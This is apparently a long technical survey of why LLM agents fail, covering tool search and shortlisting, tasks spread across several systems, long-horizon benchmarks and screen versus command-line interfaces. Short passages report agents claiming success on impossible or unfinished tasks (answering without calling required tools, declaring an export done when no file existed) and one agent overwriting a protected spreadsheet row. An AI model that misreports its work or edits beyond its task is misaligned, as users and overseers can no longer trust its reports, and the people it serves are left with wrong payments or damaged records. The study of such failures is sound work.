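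*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* used the measure to train a small program that reads down the ranked list and decides where to stop for each request. On the 370 functions, its lists averaged 7.4 tools and contained the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. The program's lists scored about 5.5 bits on the measure, and the fixed list scored 2.7. But a program trained with a simpler reward for short lists reached 88.9% with an average of 6.4 tools, so most of the reduction seems to come from varying the length rather than from this formula. Search quality mattered more than the formula or the varying length. With an embedding search, a fixed list of five contained the right tool 97.5% of the time.

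The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from adaptive lists, which averaged 2.2 tools in this test, and 87.1% of the time from a fixed five. These figures cover only requests where the right tool was on the list, which was 76.9% of requests for the adaptive lists and 84.2% for the fixed five. The adaptive group was easier because the adaptive lists more often left out the right tool when the search had not ranked it first, and the model makes most of its mistakes on those requests. By the paper's breakdown, this difference accounts for about 2.5 of the 6 points. Over all 120 requests, the model chose the right tool 73.3% of the time with the fixed five and 71.7% with the adaptive lists, a difference of two requests. The shorter lists saved tokens without measurably changing how often the model chose the right tool.

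Bits-over-Random has two limits as a guide to failure risk. First, it describes the search but not the model that chooses from the results. *The 99% Success Paradox* points out that listing all 58 tools in Anthropic's example scores zero bits, and links this to agents choosing the wrong tools. But zero bits only means that nothing has narrowed the list, and GPT-5.4 chose well from far longer lists. Second, the usual version of the measure counts a list as a success if it contains at least one useful tool, while the refund needs four. If those four are among the 58, a random list of five includes at least one of them 31% of the time, but all four only about once in 85,000 draws.

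### Tool search in commercial products

In Anthropic's version, the model searches for tools itself. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, the developer sends every tool definition with each request but marks most of them as deferred. The model's context starts with only the search tool and any tools the developer left unmarked. The model writes a text pattern or a plain-language query, and Anthropic's servers return up to five matching tools by default. Their full definitions enter the context, and the model then calls one. The catalogue can hold up to 10,000 deferred tools.

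The main purpose of a shortlist is to save tokens. Besides the 58-tool example, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, reports that tool definitions for the project tracker Jira alone take about 17,000 tokens, and that the company had seen definitions take up 134,000. In a setup with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the tokens used before work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. Accuracy also rose, from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with Opus 4.5, so failures fell by about half and two fifths respectively. The accuracy figures come from Anthropic's internal tests of its own feature, and the announcement gives neither the tasks nor the number of tools used in them.

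Newer tests mostly show lower token use without higher accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, compared the two designs on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with 36 servers connected. Tool search cut total tokens by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. OpenAI's design also keeps a brief list of the available tools in context, so the model has at least a mention of each tool before looking up its definition.

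In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) compared their company Arcade's tool search service with giving the agent a list of 100 tools, using 30 office workflows. The agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the list. Search reduced input tokens by 17% overall, but each search adds a turn in which the harness resends the conversation. Compared with using the list, sessions with one search typically used 28% fewer tokens, and sessions with three used 32% more.

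Whether a shortlist helps can also depend on the subject. *TRACER* (2026) scored each tool choice separately, with the correct earlier steps already filled in. On its main test, showing GPT-5.4 five tools out of 128 improved accuracy by 4.7 points over showing them all. On a banking test, the same model scored 3.4 points higher with the full list than with the best shortlist.

One outside test of Anthropic's tool search found that it often missed the right tool, but the test was small and came from a competitor. Arcade.dev loaded 4,027 tools into the early beta and made 25 simple requests, such as posting a message in Slack. The right tool was among the results 14 times with text patterns and 16 times with plain-language queries. With only 25 requests, the true rate for plain-language queries could plausibly be from about 45% to 80%. In one of the misses, the search returned "search for videos"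 instead of "search videos", which may have done the same job.

### Showing only the tools that can work next

Both kinds of search find tools that resemble the request, but a tool can fit the request and still be useless at the current step. For example, "Create refund" can't run until the agent knows the amount. Such dependencies are common in the toolkits that Partee and colleagues examined, where 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

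Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, use these dependencies to filter the list. Each tool gets a short contract stating what it requires and what it produces. Their method, causal minimal tool filtering, starts from what the agent already knows, finds the shortest chain of tools that reaches the goal, and shows the agent only the first tool in that chain. It repeats this after every call. In their example, a user wants to move a dentist appointment. "Update event" requires an event number that only "search events" can supply, so the agent sees "search events" and then "update event". For the refund, it would see "get order" and then "create refund".

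They tested six ways of filtering 100 tools with four models on 102 calendar, email and file tasks.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 5.7 | 65% |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% |
| Only the next tool on the chain | 1 | 99% |

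The keyword shortlists did worse than the full list, so shortening a list can raise the failure rate. Checking preconditions alone did not help either, because many tools can run without bringing the goal any closer. Shortlisting worked when it was based on the chain of tool calls that leads to the goal.

The 99% measures the filter more than the agents, because a model that sees one tool has nothing to choose. The researchers wrote the contracts and the goals themselves, gave each task one correct chain, and simulated the tools' outputs. A real shop would have to write accurate contracts for several hundred tools and turn each customer's message into a formal goal. The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 already completed every task with all 100 tools visible.

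A carelessly written contract could make the method dangerous. If "refund all orders" requires no order details and lists "refund issued" among its effects, calling it is the shortest route to refunding order 4417. Suresh Babu and Iyer include an optional penalty for risky tools in their formula, but they considered only chain length in their main experiment.

### When the right tool never appears

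A shortlist spares the agent a full list, which can be confusing, but it may omit a tool the agent needs. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) tested the effect of such omissions on an agent attempting 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent saw the top 16 results of a search over 456 operations. It completed all 21 tasks for which the shortlist included every necessary operation, but only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks were harder, but the agent completed 26 of them when Zhang showed it exactly the operations they required. Missing operations therefore explain most of the failures, although having fewer irrelevant operations to choose from may also have helped.

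A shortlist is much more likely to omit a needed tool when the task requires several. On a large public test of tool search, Zhang found that the top ten results contained everything needed for 58% to 67% of requests that call for one tool, but for only 8% to 17% of those that call for four or more. One reason is that a request states the goal but not the steps before it. For example, "Refund order 4417" resembles "create refund" but not "update customer record", even if the task needs both tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) also warns that a search may repeatedly miss a badly described tool, with no mechanism to detect the problem.

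Zhang's agent could search only once. In Arcade's test, the agent could search repeatedly, and its first search returned every needed tool in 304 of 327 sessions, though the catalogue held only 100 tools. In the remaining sessions, the first search missed 24 needed tools. Ranking caused one of these misses. The agent had not asked for the other 23 tools, but it found 10 of them in later searches. Search is also not the main weakness of strong models on hard tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test with images and 511 tools, GPT-5.4 found 87% of the expected tools and called 83%, but passed only 41.5% of the scenarios.

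An agent that does not notice that a tool it needs is missing has no reason to search again. In Anthropic's system, a search that matches nothing returns an empty list rather than an error. A partial match may be worse for the shop. If the search returns "create credit note" but not "create refund", the agent may issue a credit note and report success.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai et al., 2026) tested whether models notice a missing tool. The researchers removed the essential tools from 1,036 tasks and told each model to judge whether the task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, carried on in 23.5% of cases, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, in 73.9%. On the customer-service tasks from τ-bench, GPT-5.5 carried on in 35.5% of cases. In 91 of 100 inspected cases where a model had finished an impossible task anyway, it had gone straight to a final answer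 without calling any required tool. Cheng and colleagues suspect the models had memorised benchmark answers, but in the shop the same behaviour would mean telling a customer that a refund had been made when it hadn't.

The rate fell to 2.6% when Qwen3.5-122B planned the task and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, carried out the plan. A planner that rejected every task would have a rate of zero, so a company would also need to count how often its planner rejects tasks the agent could have done.

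Anthropic's documentation recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools always visible and telling the agent which kinds of tools it can search for. The shop's agent would then always see the four refund tools, and it would have a reason to search again when a less-used tool is missing.

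## Tasks whose state is spread over several systems

An agent that can see every tool it needs may still fail because the facts it must read and the records it must change are in different systems. Suppose a customer who bought two jackets emails the shop to return one. The request is in a mailbox, the price is in the customer database, and the accountant pays refunds from a spreadsheet. The job takes perhaps a dozen tool calls, and an agent would probably fail less often if it made the same number of calls within the customer database alone.

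The agent reads one system at a time. If a colleague edits a spreadsheet row while the agent is reading email, the agent won't have the new value until it reads the spreadsheet again. The agent must also carry values between systems itself. For example, it reads a price in one result and writes it out in a later call, perhaps with thousands of words of other text in between. Within a single database, a command could copy the price directly from one table to another.

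When two systems disagree, the agent needs to know which record is authoritative. An email may give one address and the database another, and the tool definitions rarely specify which to use. The agent can also update one system but not another. Most business databases can group changes into a transaction, which applies all of them or none, but a mailbox, a spreadsheet and a database from three suppliers rarely share such a mechanism.

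### A partial update from start to finish

The agent reads the email, looks up the order and finds that each jacket costs 40 euros. It enters a 40-euro refund for order 4417 in the refund spreadsheet. Then it opens the order in the customer database to mark the jacket as returned, and notices a voucher that had reduced the price to 36 euros. It records a 36-euro refund there and emails the customer to expect that amount. It never corrects the spreadsheet, so the accountant pays the customer 40 euros on Friday.

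Every call in this run succeeded, and a final-state check that reads only the customer database would pass it. Someone discovers the mistake when they compare the bank statement with the database, and then has to work out which figure was right.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, describes similar failures in real runs. In one task, the agent enters approved purchases in a workbook while new rules and corrections arrive by team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval.

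### Multiplying the reliability of each step

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each of n steps succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps do not affect one another, and that the agent never repairs an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. Its success rate falls below one half at 69 steps, or at 693 steps if it gets 99.9% of them right.

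The formula has no term for the number of systems, so fifty steps across a mailbox, a spreadsheet and a database should succeed as often as fifty steps in one of them, unless spreading the work out makes individual steps less reliable or makes later steps depend on earlier ones.

Success rates can also be higher than the model predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty and agents correct some of their mistakes. If an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, it still averages 99% per step, but it completes 68% of 50-step tasks rather than the predicted 61%. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its errors has an effective reliability of 99.5% per step and completes 78%.

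Hidden errors are harder to recover from, because an agent can't repair damage it hasn't noticed. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes an agent working on a database-recovery task. Early in the run, the agent read the database with an ordinary command. The command succeeded without an error, but it also deleted a log file that held the only copy of six missing records. The agent later rebuilt the log, destroyed it again with the same command, and worked out what was happening only at its 95th call, shortly before time ran out.

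Agents often fail to recover from a fault even when someone else has already identified it. Huang and Lim took 120 failed runs with a verified fault and had the same agent continue from the point of failure. It completed 35% of the tasks. Because these runs had already failed, the figure doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves in general.

### Long tasks compared with their own parts

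Peng and colleagues, whose example of four repairs appeared earlier, propose a way to test whether a long task is harder than its steps. Researchers first run each stage separately from a clean starting point and multiply the success rates to get an expected rate for the whole. Then they run the whole task and compare:

horizon residual = ln(expected success rate ÷ observed success rate)

A residual of zero means that the whole task is as hard as its parts predict, and a positive residual means that it is harder. The four repairs have an expected success rate of 41% and an observed rate of 10%, which gives a residual of 1.41.

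The position paper contains no experiments and reports finding no published study that makes the full comparison. The closest study it cites is ChainSWE, which links 304 software bugs from 54 projects into 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each bug from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Multiplying p across steps can't explain this gap, because both figures are rates per bug and would be equal if the steps were independent.

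Of the 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code. Some of these failures would be due to chance, since an agent may fail on a second attempt. But chance should also lead agents to fix some bugs in the chain that they had failed to fix from correct code, and it would not lower the average by 22 points.

SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, shows a larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more on its 98 development milestones when each milestone started from a clean copy of the code, but at most 38% when they worked continuously on one codebase. A third experiment kept the length and format of an agent's history fixed and varied the number of errors in it. Agents answered more accurately when the history contained fewer errors, so accuracy depends on the history's content as well as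 its length.

These experiments are strong evidence that steps are not independent. They don't show that having several systems makes things worse, because the coding agents worked in one codebase at a time. But the same mechanism should be at least as strong in the shop, because the agent that handles the jacket has no test that compares the spreadsheet with the database, whereas a coding agent can run the tests and see that an earlier change has broken something.

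### HORIZON: how success falls as tasks grow

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks and recorded more than 3,100 runs. Their benchmark, HORIZON, contains over 700 tasks in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions that could complete it, so repeating a failed click doesn't make the task count as longer. Buying headphones under a price limit, for instance, takes at least eight actions.

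The researchers lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by inserting extra steps that every solution required, such as a permission check or another filter. They lengthened the web and robot tasks by joining several independent tasks into one. Each longer set of tasks included the shorter ones and added new ones. The researchers ran every set three times with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

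Success held fairly steady or declined slowly over the first extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on the web tasks and later on the operating-system and database tasks, while success on the robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start. If p were constant, the success rate would lose the most points at the beginning and then level off. A plateau followed by a steep drop suggests that individual steps become less reliable as the task grows. The evidence is not conclusive, because one extension can add one step or three, and the added steps may be harder than the original ones.

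A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. The researchers attribute 72.5% to problems that arise during the work: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, planning badly, and building on earlier mistakes. The other 27.5% come from limits of the agent itself, such as running out of memory, overlooking a rule still in its context, or making a false assumption. In one database example, the agent forgot to filter deleted records out of an early table, so every later total that used the table was too high.

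On 40 failed runs, the model's labels agreed well with one human's (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two humans agreed less with each other (0.61), so the exact shares depend on who labels the runs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures are the main failures on long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Both models they plot date from 2025, and newer models have since made large gains on much longer tasks.

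### OSWorld 2.0: hours of office work

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. The agent works on a desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites that XLANG Lab built for the benchmark, including copies of an email service, a bank and a team chat. Tasks involve 2.44 applications on average, and 64.8% require at least two.

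In the reimbursement task, the agent reads the expense rules in a PDF, finds receipts in the mailbox, matches them with charges at the bank, takes the employee's details from an old report and fills in a claim on another site. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent has to ask the user to settle one inconsistency in the records.

A program checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires every checkpoint to pass, while the partial score is the average share that pass. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original paper, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, but it scored 83.5% on the older benchmark's short tasks.

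Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines results from the paper (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8) with later ones from the MAI-UI Team's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page (GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5) and a leaderboard run by Steel (Fable 5.1). The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average partial score on the tasks the agent did not complete.

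| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 13.9% | 40.0% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for the Fable 5.1 run, and Snorkel AI lists a second score for Opus 5, 31.4%, with the same effort level and tool, presumably because some other setting differed. But the rate of full completion has roughly doubled since the paper appeared in June 2026.

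The last column is a rough guide to partial updates. When Opus 5 fails a task, it has typically met three fifths of the checks. Better models get closer to completing the tasks they fail, which may make their failures harder for a person to spot. About a third of the tasks require only one application, so not every missed check is a mismatch between two systems.

These scores also show that p^n can be badly wrong when p is an average. If Opus 5 had an independent 77.7% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete about one task in a thousand. It completes more than four in ten because its failures cluster in certain tasks, as they did when Li, Ko and colleagues ran it repeatedly on business tasks.

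Agents still fail more often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes, though each rate is based on a small number of tasks. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, because agents' average score was below 30% on 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour. Some of these low-scoring tasks involve a pop-up that keeps moving or a video that the agent has to check visually.

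XLANG Lab examined the failed runs and found that agents had dropped stated requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. It found few problems with basic clicking or coding. Agents scored lowest where they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources or notice that something had changed. These difficulties resemble those in the jacket example, although all of them can also occur within one application. The models also made little attempt to correct themselves, and none spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

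### Results by number of applications

OSWorld 2.0 breaks down its main results by task time and type of difficulty. The best source for a comparison by number of applications is *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 181 office tasks built from 17 Windows programs. Some tasks stay in one program, some move through several in a fixed order, and some also require a decision along the way, such as sending a different email if a figure is missing. The remaining tasks are impossible, and the agent should say so.

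The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 35.9% of the single-program tasks, 17.5% of the fixed sequences across programs and 14.0% of those that also required a decision. The three groups also differ in length, needing at least 9.7, 18.1 and 27.8 actions on average. If p, the chance of success per action, stayed at the value that gives 35.9% for 9.7 actions, the model would complete about 15% of the second group and 5% of the third. It did better than that on both, so length alone could account for the whole decline, and these figures are not strong evidence that more programs cause more failures.

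Li, Li and colleagues compared single-program and multi-program tasks of nearly equal length, which needed at least 10.9 and 11.3 actions on average. Agents completed 46.15% of the single-program tasks and 14.29% of the multi-program tasks, and reached 65.7% and 35.1% of the intermediate checkpoints. The researchers conclude that switching between programs and keeping track of their state is the main bottleneck.

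This comparison is the most direct evidence available that the number of systems itself matters, but it is weak. It doesn't include the number of tasks in each group. The percentages would fit 6 successes out of 13 and 1 out of 7, and with groups that small, a gap of this size could easily be chance. With several times as many tasks, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The two groups also contain different tasks, so the multi-program tasks may have had harder individual steps.

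The same benchmark records where each run first went wrong, which provides another test of whether p is constant. On the multi-program tasks, Gemini 3 Flash failed the first checkpoint in 23% of runs. Of the runs that passed it, 34% failed the second, and of those that passed both, 42% failed the third. For Gemini 3 Pro, the shares were 39%, 37% and 52%. Failure rates generally rose at later checkpoints, either because the work was harder or because the agent had more to keep track of.

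All of these agents worked through a screen, so some of the failures may come from misplaced clicks. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) avoids that problem by giving agents structured tools, mostly through MCP. The benchmark, also known as Toolathlon, has 108 tasks that draw on 32 applications, and a program checks the final state of each task. In one task, the agent collects homework from a mailbox, runs each student's program and enters a grade in the course system. Some students have submitted more than once, so the agent has to identify the latest version and grade only that one.

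Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, completed 38.6% of tasks. It solved 51.9% at least once in three attempts and 20.4% in all three. So multi-system work was hard for 2025 models even without a graphical interface, though the benchmark doesn't measure how much easier the same work would have been in one system.

Longer tasks were not clearly harder here. Li, Zhao and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns the models took. The middle group was harder than the shortest, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest group than on the middle one. The researchers suspect that agents often stop before they have looked at everything they need. That would also distort the grouping, because a task that most models give up on early would count as short.

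### How to separate systems from steps

No published experiment has varied the number of systems holding an office task's data while keeping everything else the same. Work on robots shows how one might do this. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, Wang and Li (2026) distinguish the number of actions in a task from the facts the agent has to track. In their example, a robot puts a lipstick in a bag. In one version the lipstick is in plain view, and in the other it may be in any of several drawers, or someone may move it during the task.

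The study measures three demands separately: how long the agent must remember a fact, how much it must search to find one, and how many facts change without its knowledge. Its 588 test cases come from running each of 84 simulated scenes once undisturbed and six times with a different disturbance each time, such as moving an object to the wrong place.

In the shop example, a researcher could store the email, the refund list and the order in three tables of one database, then in three separate systems, while keeping the task, the number of actions, the number of visible tools and the call format the same. Further versions could add an outdated copy of the price or change the order record while the agent is working. Checking all three records at the end would reveal the 40-euro row in the spreadsheet.

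The researcher would also run each stage on its own from a clean start, as Peng and colleagues recommend. Suppose each of three stages succeeds 95% of the time in both versions, so the expected rate for the whole task is 86%. If the agent completes 85% of tasks in the single database but only 65% across three systems, the residuals are 0.01 and 0.28. The loss across three systems then comes from something that happens between the stages, such as a value copied wrongly or a record never revisited. If instead each stage on its own succeeds only 87% of the time in the three-system version, the expected rate is 66%, close to the observed 65%. In that case, the shop would do better to make each system easier to use than to improve how the agent carries information between them.

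## Screens, command lines and APIs as ways to act

Published comparisons disagree about whether agents fail least when they work through a screen, typed commands or an API. In a study of 440 desktop tasks, the best screen agent beat the best command-line agent by 11 percentage points. On phones, command-line agents did better, and in PowerPoint an API agent led by 17 points. In a comparison from November 2026, screen and API agents scored within four points of each other.

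Much of the disagreement comes from operation coverage, which is how many of a task's required operations the commands or API can perform. A screen designed for people usually gives access to nearly everything a program can do, but the agent has to find each control and complete every step correctly.

### One edit through each interface

Suppose a project in the audio editor Audacity contains three tracks, all with the default name "Audio Track". An agent has to rename them "Drums", "Bass" and "Synth", from top to bottom, and save the project. Working through the screen, it clicks the small arrow on the first track's panel, picks "Name..." from the menu, types "Drums" and presses Enter. It does the same for the other two tracks and then presses Ctrl+S, for a total of 13 actions.

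Most of these actions depend on reading a picture. The agent may misread it and name the bottom track "Bass". It may miss the "Name..." control, which stays hidden until the menu opens. It may also act on a stale view, a screenshot or other reading that no longer matches the program. If a new track appears at the top after the last screenshot, the other tracks move down and the next click hits the wrong one. The agent may also stop early, with the names changed on the screen but not saved. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent added the right labels to an Audacity recording, used the export window and declared the task done, although the required text file did not exist.

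Through a command line, the same edit could take four commands: three that each give a track's number and new name, and one to save. An API would need about as many calls. The agent has fewer steps to get wrong, but it can perform only the operations the developer provided. In another run from the same study, an agent had to relabel four objects in the design program FreeCAD. The command-line tool tried to read the FreeCAD file as if it were in the tool's own format and crashed. The agent found no other command for the job and gave up.

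Commands may also lack a default that the screen would supply. When a person adds a sphere from FreeCAD's menu, the program gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person can then change the visible label to "Planet". An agent using commands had to set both names and chose "Planet" for both, so a check for the internal name "Sphere" failed.

An agent that acts through commands sometimes can't see what they changed. One task asked for a change to Audacity's default sample format, but the available commands gave no access to the program's preferences. The agent changed a different setting with a plausible name, which left the default sample format as it was. An agent using the screen could have seen the old value in the preferences window.

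Quotation marks and spaces have special meanings on a command line, so renaming a track "Rock 'n' Roll" can fail unless the agent quotes or escapes the name correctly. An API call avoids this problem because it passes the name as a separate value.

### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

In their June 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues took the commands from CLI-Anything, an open-source project that wraps desktop applications in command-line tools. They chose 18 applications with such tools, including Audacity, Chrome and programs from the LibreOffice suite, and adapted tasks from an earlier benchmark. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the result, dropped tasks that made sense through only one interface, and added others to keep the set balanced. Both kinds of agent received the same instructions, starting states and final-state checks, and an agent passed a task only if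 every check succeeded.

Screen agents could click, drag, type and scroll but not run code. Command-line agents could make changes only through CLI-Anything's commands or others that its tools recommend. They could look at files but not edit them directly, a rule the researchers enforced through the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed for each model that worked by command line.

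| Model | Screen | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2 |

In the study's main comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% using the screen, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 48.2% using the command line. When both agents use the same model, the gap grows to between 24 and 35 points. Some of that gap may come from the harness, because the command-line agents ran in Codex or Claude Code and the screen agents did not.

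The model also mattered. With identical commands, GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4. On word-processing tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 64% and GPT-5.4 passed 5%. Working by command was also faster. GPT-5.5 averaged 188 seconds per task using commands, while GPT-5.4 took 456 seconds using the screen.

The next table shows the results for each kind of work. Its last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers supplied the missing operations.

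| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 47.1 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| Audio | 73.5 | 42.9 | 81.6 |
| Notes and references | 42.9 | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2 | 9.8 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 51.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| Video and streaming | 60.5 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
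| Presentations | 78.1 | 46.9 | 65.6 |
| Communication | 70.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| Game development | 84.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Web | 88.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |

With the original commands, results varied much more across kinds of work than they did on the screen. How visual a task looks is a poor guide to which interface suits it. Commands can suit even diagrams, because a diagram file is mostly a list of shapes, labels and connectors, which commands can add directly. In one task, building a four-page diagram of a software system, every command-line agent succeeded, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the pages, labels or connectors still missing.

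### Adding the missing operations

Zhou and colleagues compared the code of the checks with the code of the commands to find out how much the missing operations had hurt performance. For each checkpoint (one property that a check inspects), they determined whether any command could reliably produce the required result. They found such a command for only 37.6% of checkpoints. For the others, no command existed, a command worked only in a few cases, or a command changed the tool's working copy without writing the result to the file that the check reads.

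GPT-5.5's pass rate of 48.2% is higher than this coverage because the audit counts checkpoints rather than tasks. The audit also counts a partly working command as a failure, even though such a command may be enough for some tasks.

The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair or add commands until every checkpoint was reachable, and ran the 440 tasks again. This time the agent passed 69.3%, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent. That is an upper bound on what filling the gaps could achieve with this agent, because GPT-5.5 could see exactly what the checks would inspect when it repaired the commands. A developer who writes commands for the shop can't see the checks and will leave some gaps. A stronger model might pass more tasks with the same commands.

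Full coverage did not help on every type of task. On web tasks the pass rate stayed at 35%, compared with 88% when agents used the screen. On documents and spreadsheets it fell by the equivalent of two or three tasks each, which could be chance. Even with full coverage, a command only helps if the agent picks it and uses it correctly.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 80 failed runs of GPT-5.4 using the screen and 80 of GPT-5.5 using commands, and gave each run one main cause. In 75 of the 80 command runs (93.8%), the main cause was missing operations or commands that did not behave as documented. This group also includes wrong guesses the agent made because the commands did not expose the information it needed.

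Of the failed runs that used a screen, 49 (61.3%) were workflow failures, in which the agent performed steps in the wrong order, skipped a confirmation or stopped too soon. In the other 31 (38.7%), the agent could not find or correctly use a control. The researchers also saw agents finish without checking that a file or setting had changed, but they counted each of those runs under whichever of the two problems also occurred in it.

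Two of the study's experiments suggest that these labels overstate the main causes. Supplying the missing operations eliminated about two fifths of the command-line failures, raising the pass rate to 69.3%. If missing operations alone had caused 94% of those failures, the pass rate should have risen to about 97%. Many of the failed runs probably contained a further mistake that would have made them fail anyway.

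The researchers rewrote the instructions for 176 screen-based tasks to spell out the procedure, including the menu paths, confirmations and order of steps. The pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task, so not knowing the workflow was probably not the main cause of failure. The average time fell by 21%, so the agent spent less effort exploring, but it still failed to carry out long sequences of clicks reliably.

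### How much the design of the commands matters

Weaknesses in CLI-Anything may explain much of the command-line agents' poor result (48.2%) in the 440-task study. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested CLI-Anything on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 17.4% of the tasks through CLI-Anything and 68.5% by writing code for the applications' own programming interfaces. It solved 72.3% with commands that the researchers' system generated from each running application and then verified, and 74.5% when commands that complete a whole goal in one step were added.

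To find out which properties make an interface easy for agents, Wu and colleagues also ran the same agents on the same 255 tasks in four releases of each of six applications. Agents succeeded more often with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

One QGIS task was to colour countries by economic output in bands of equal width. With the old release, the agent had to work out 11 bands itself and assemble them through a long chain of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The newer release has a single operation that needs only the band width, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

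The researchers conclude from such cases that agents do better when they can discover what operations exist and how to call them, when one operation matches one goal, and when they can read back the result of a change. The first two properties improved between releases, but agents had trouble reading back results in every release. The shop could check whether its payment software has a clearly described "create refund" call, whether that call completes the refund in one step, and whether another call shows the refund afterwards.

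### Phones and PowerPoint

Android phones accept typed commands through a tool called the Android Debug Bridge. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents that used this tool and received only text with agents that worked through the phone's screen. Claude Opus 4.7, using typed commands, completed 71.8% of the 116 tasks in the AndroidWorld benchmark and 51.9% of 117 generally longer tasks from MobileWorld. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best screen agent that the team could run itself, completed 69.3% and 43.2%.

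The screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while most of the command-line agents ran on frontier models, so these results don't show that commands are more reliable. On MobileWorld, the command-line results ranged from 16.8% with MiniMax M2.7 to 51.9% with Opus 4.7, a far larger spread than the gap between the interfaces. The AndroidWorld gap is about three tasks, and another screen agent, UI-Venus-1.5, has a self-reported score of 77.6% there.

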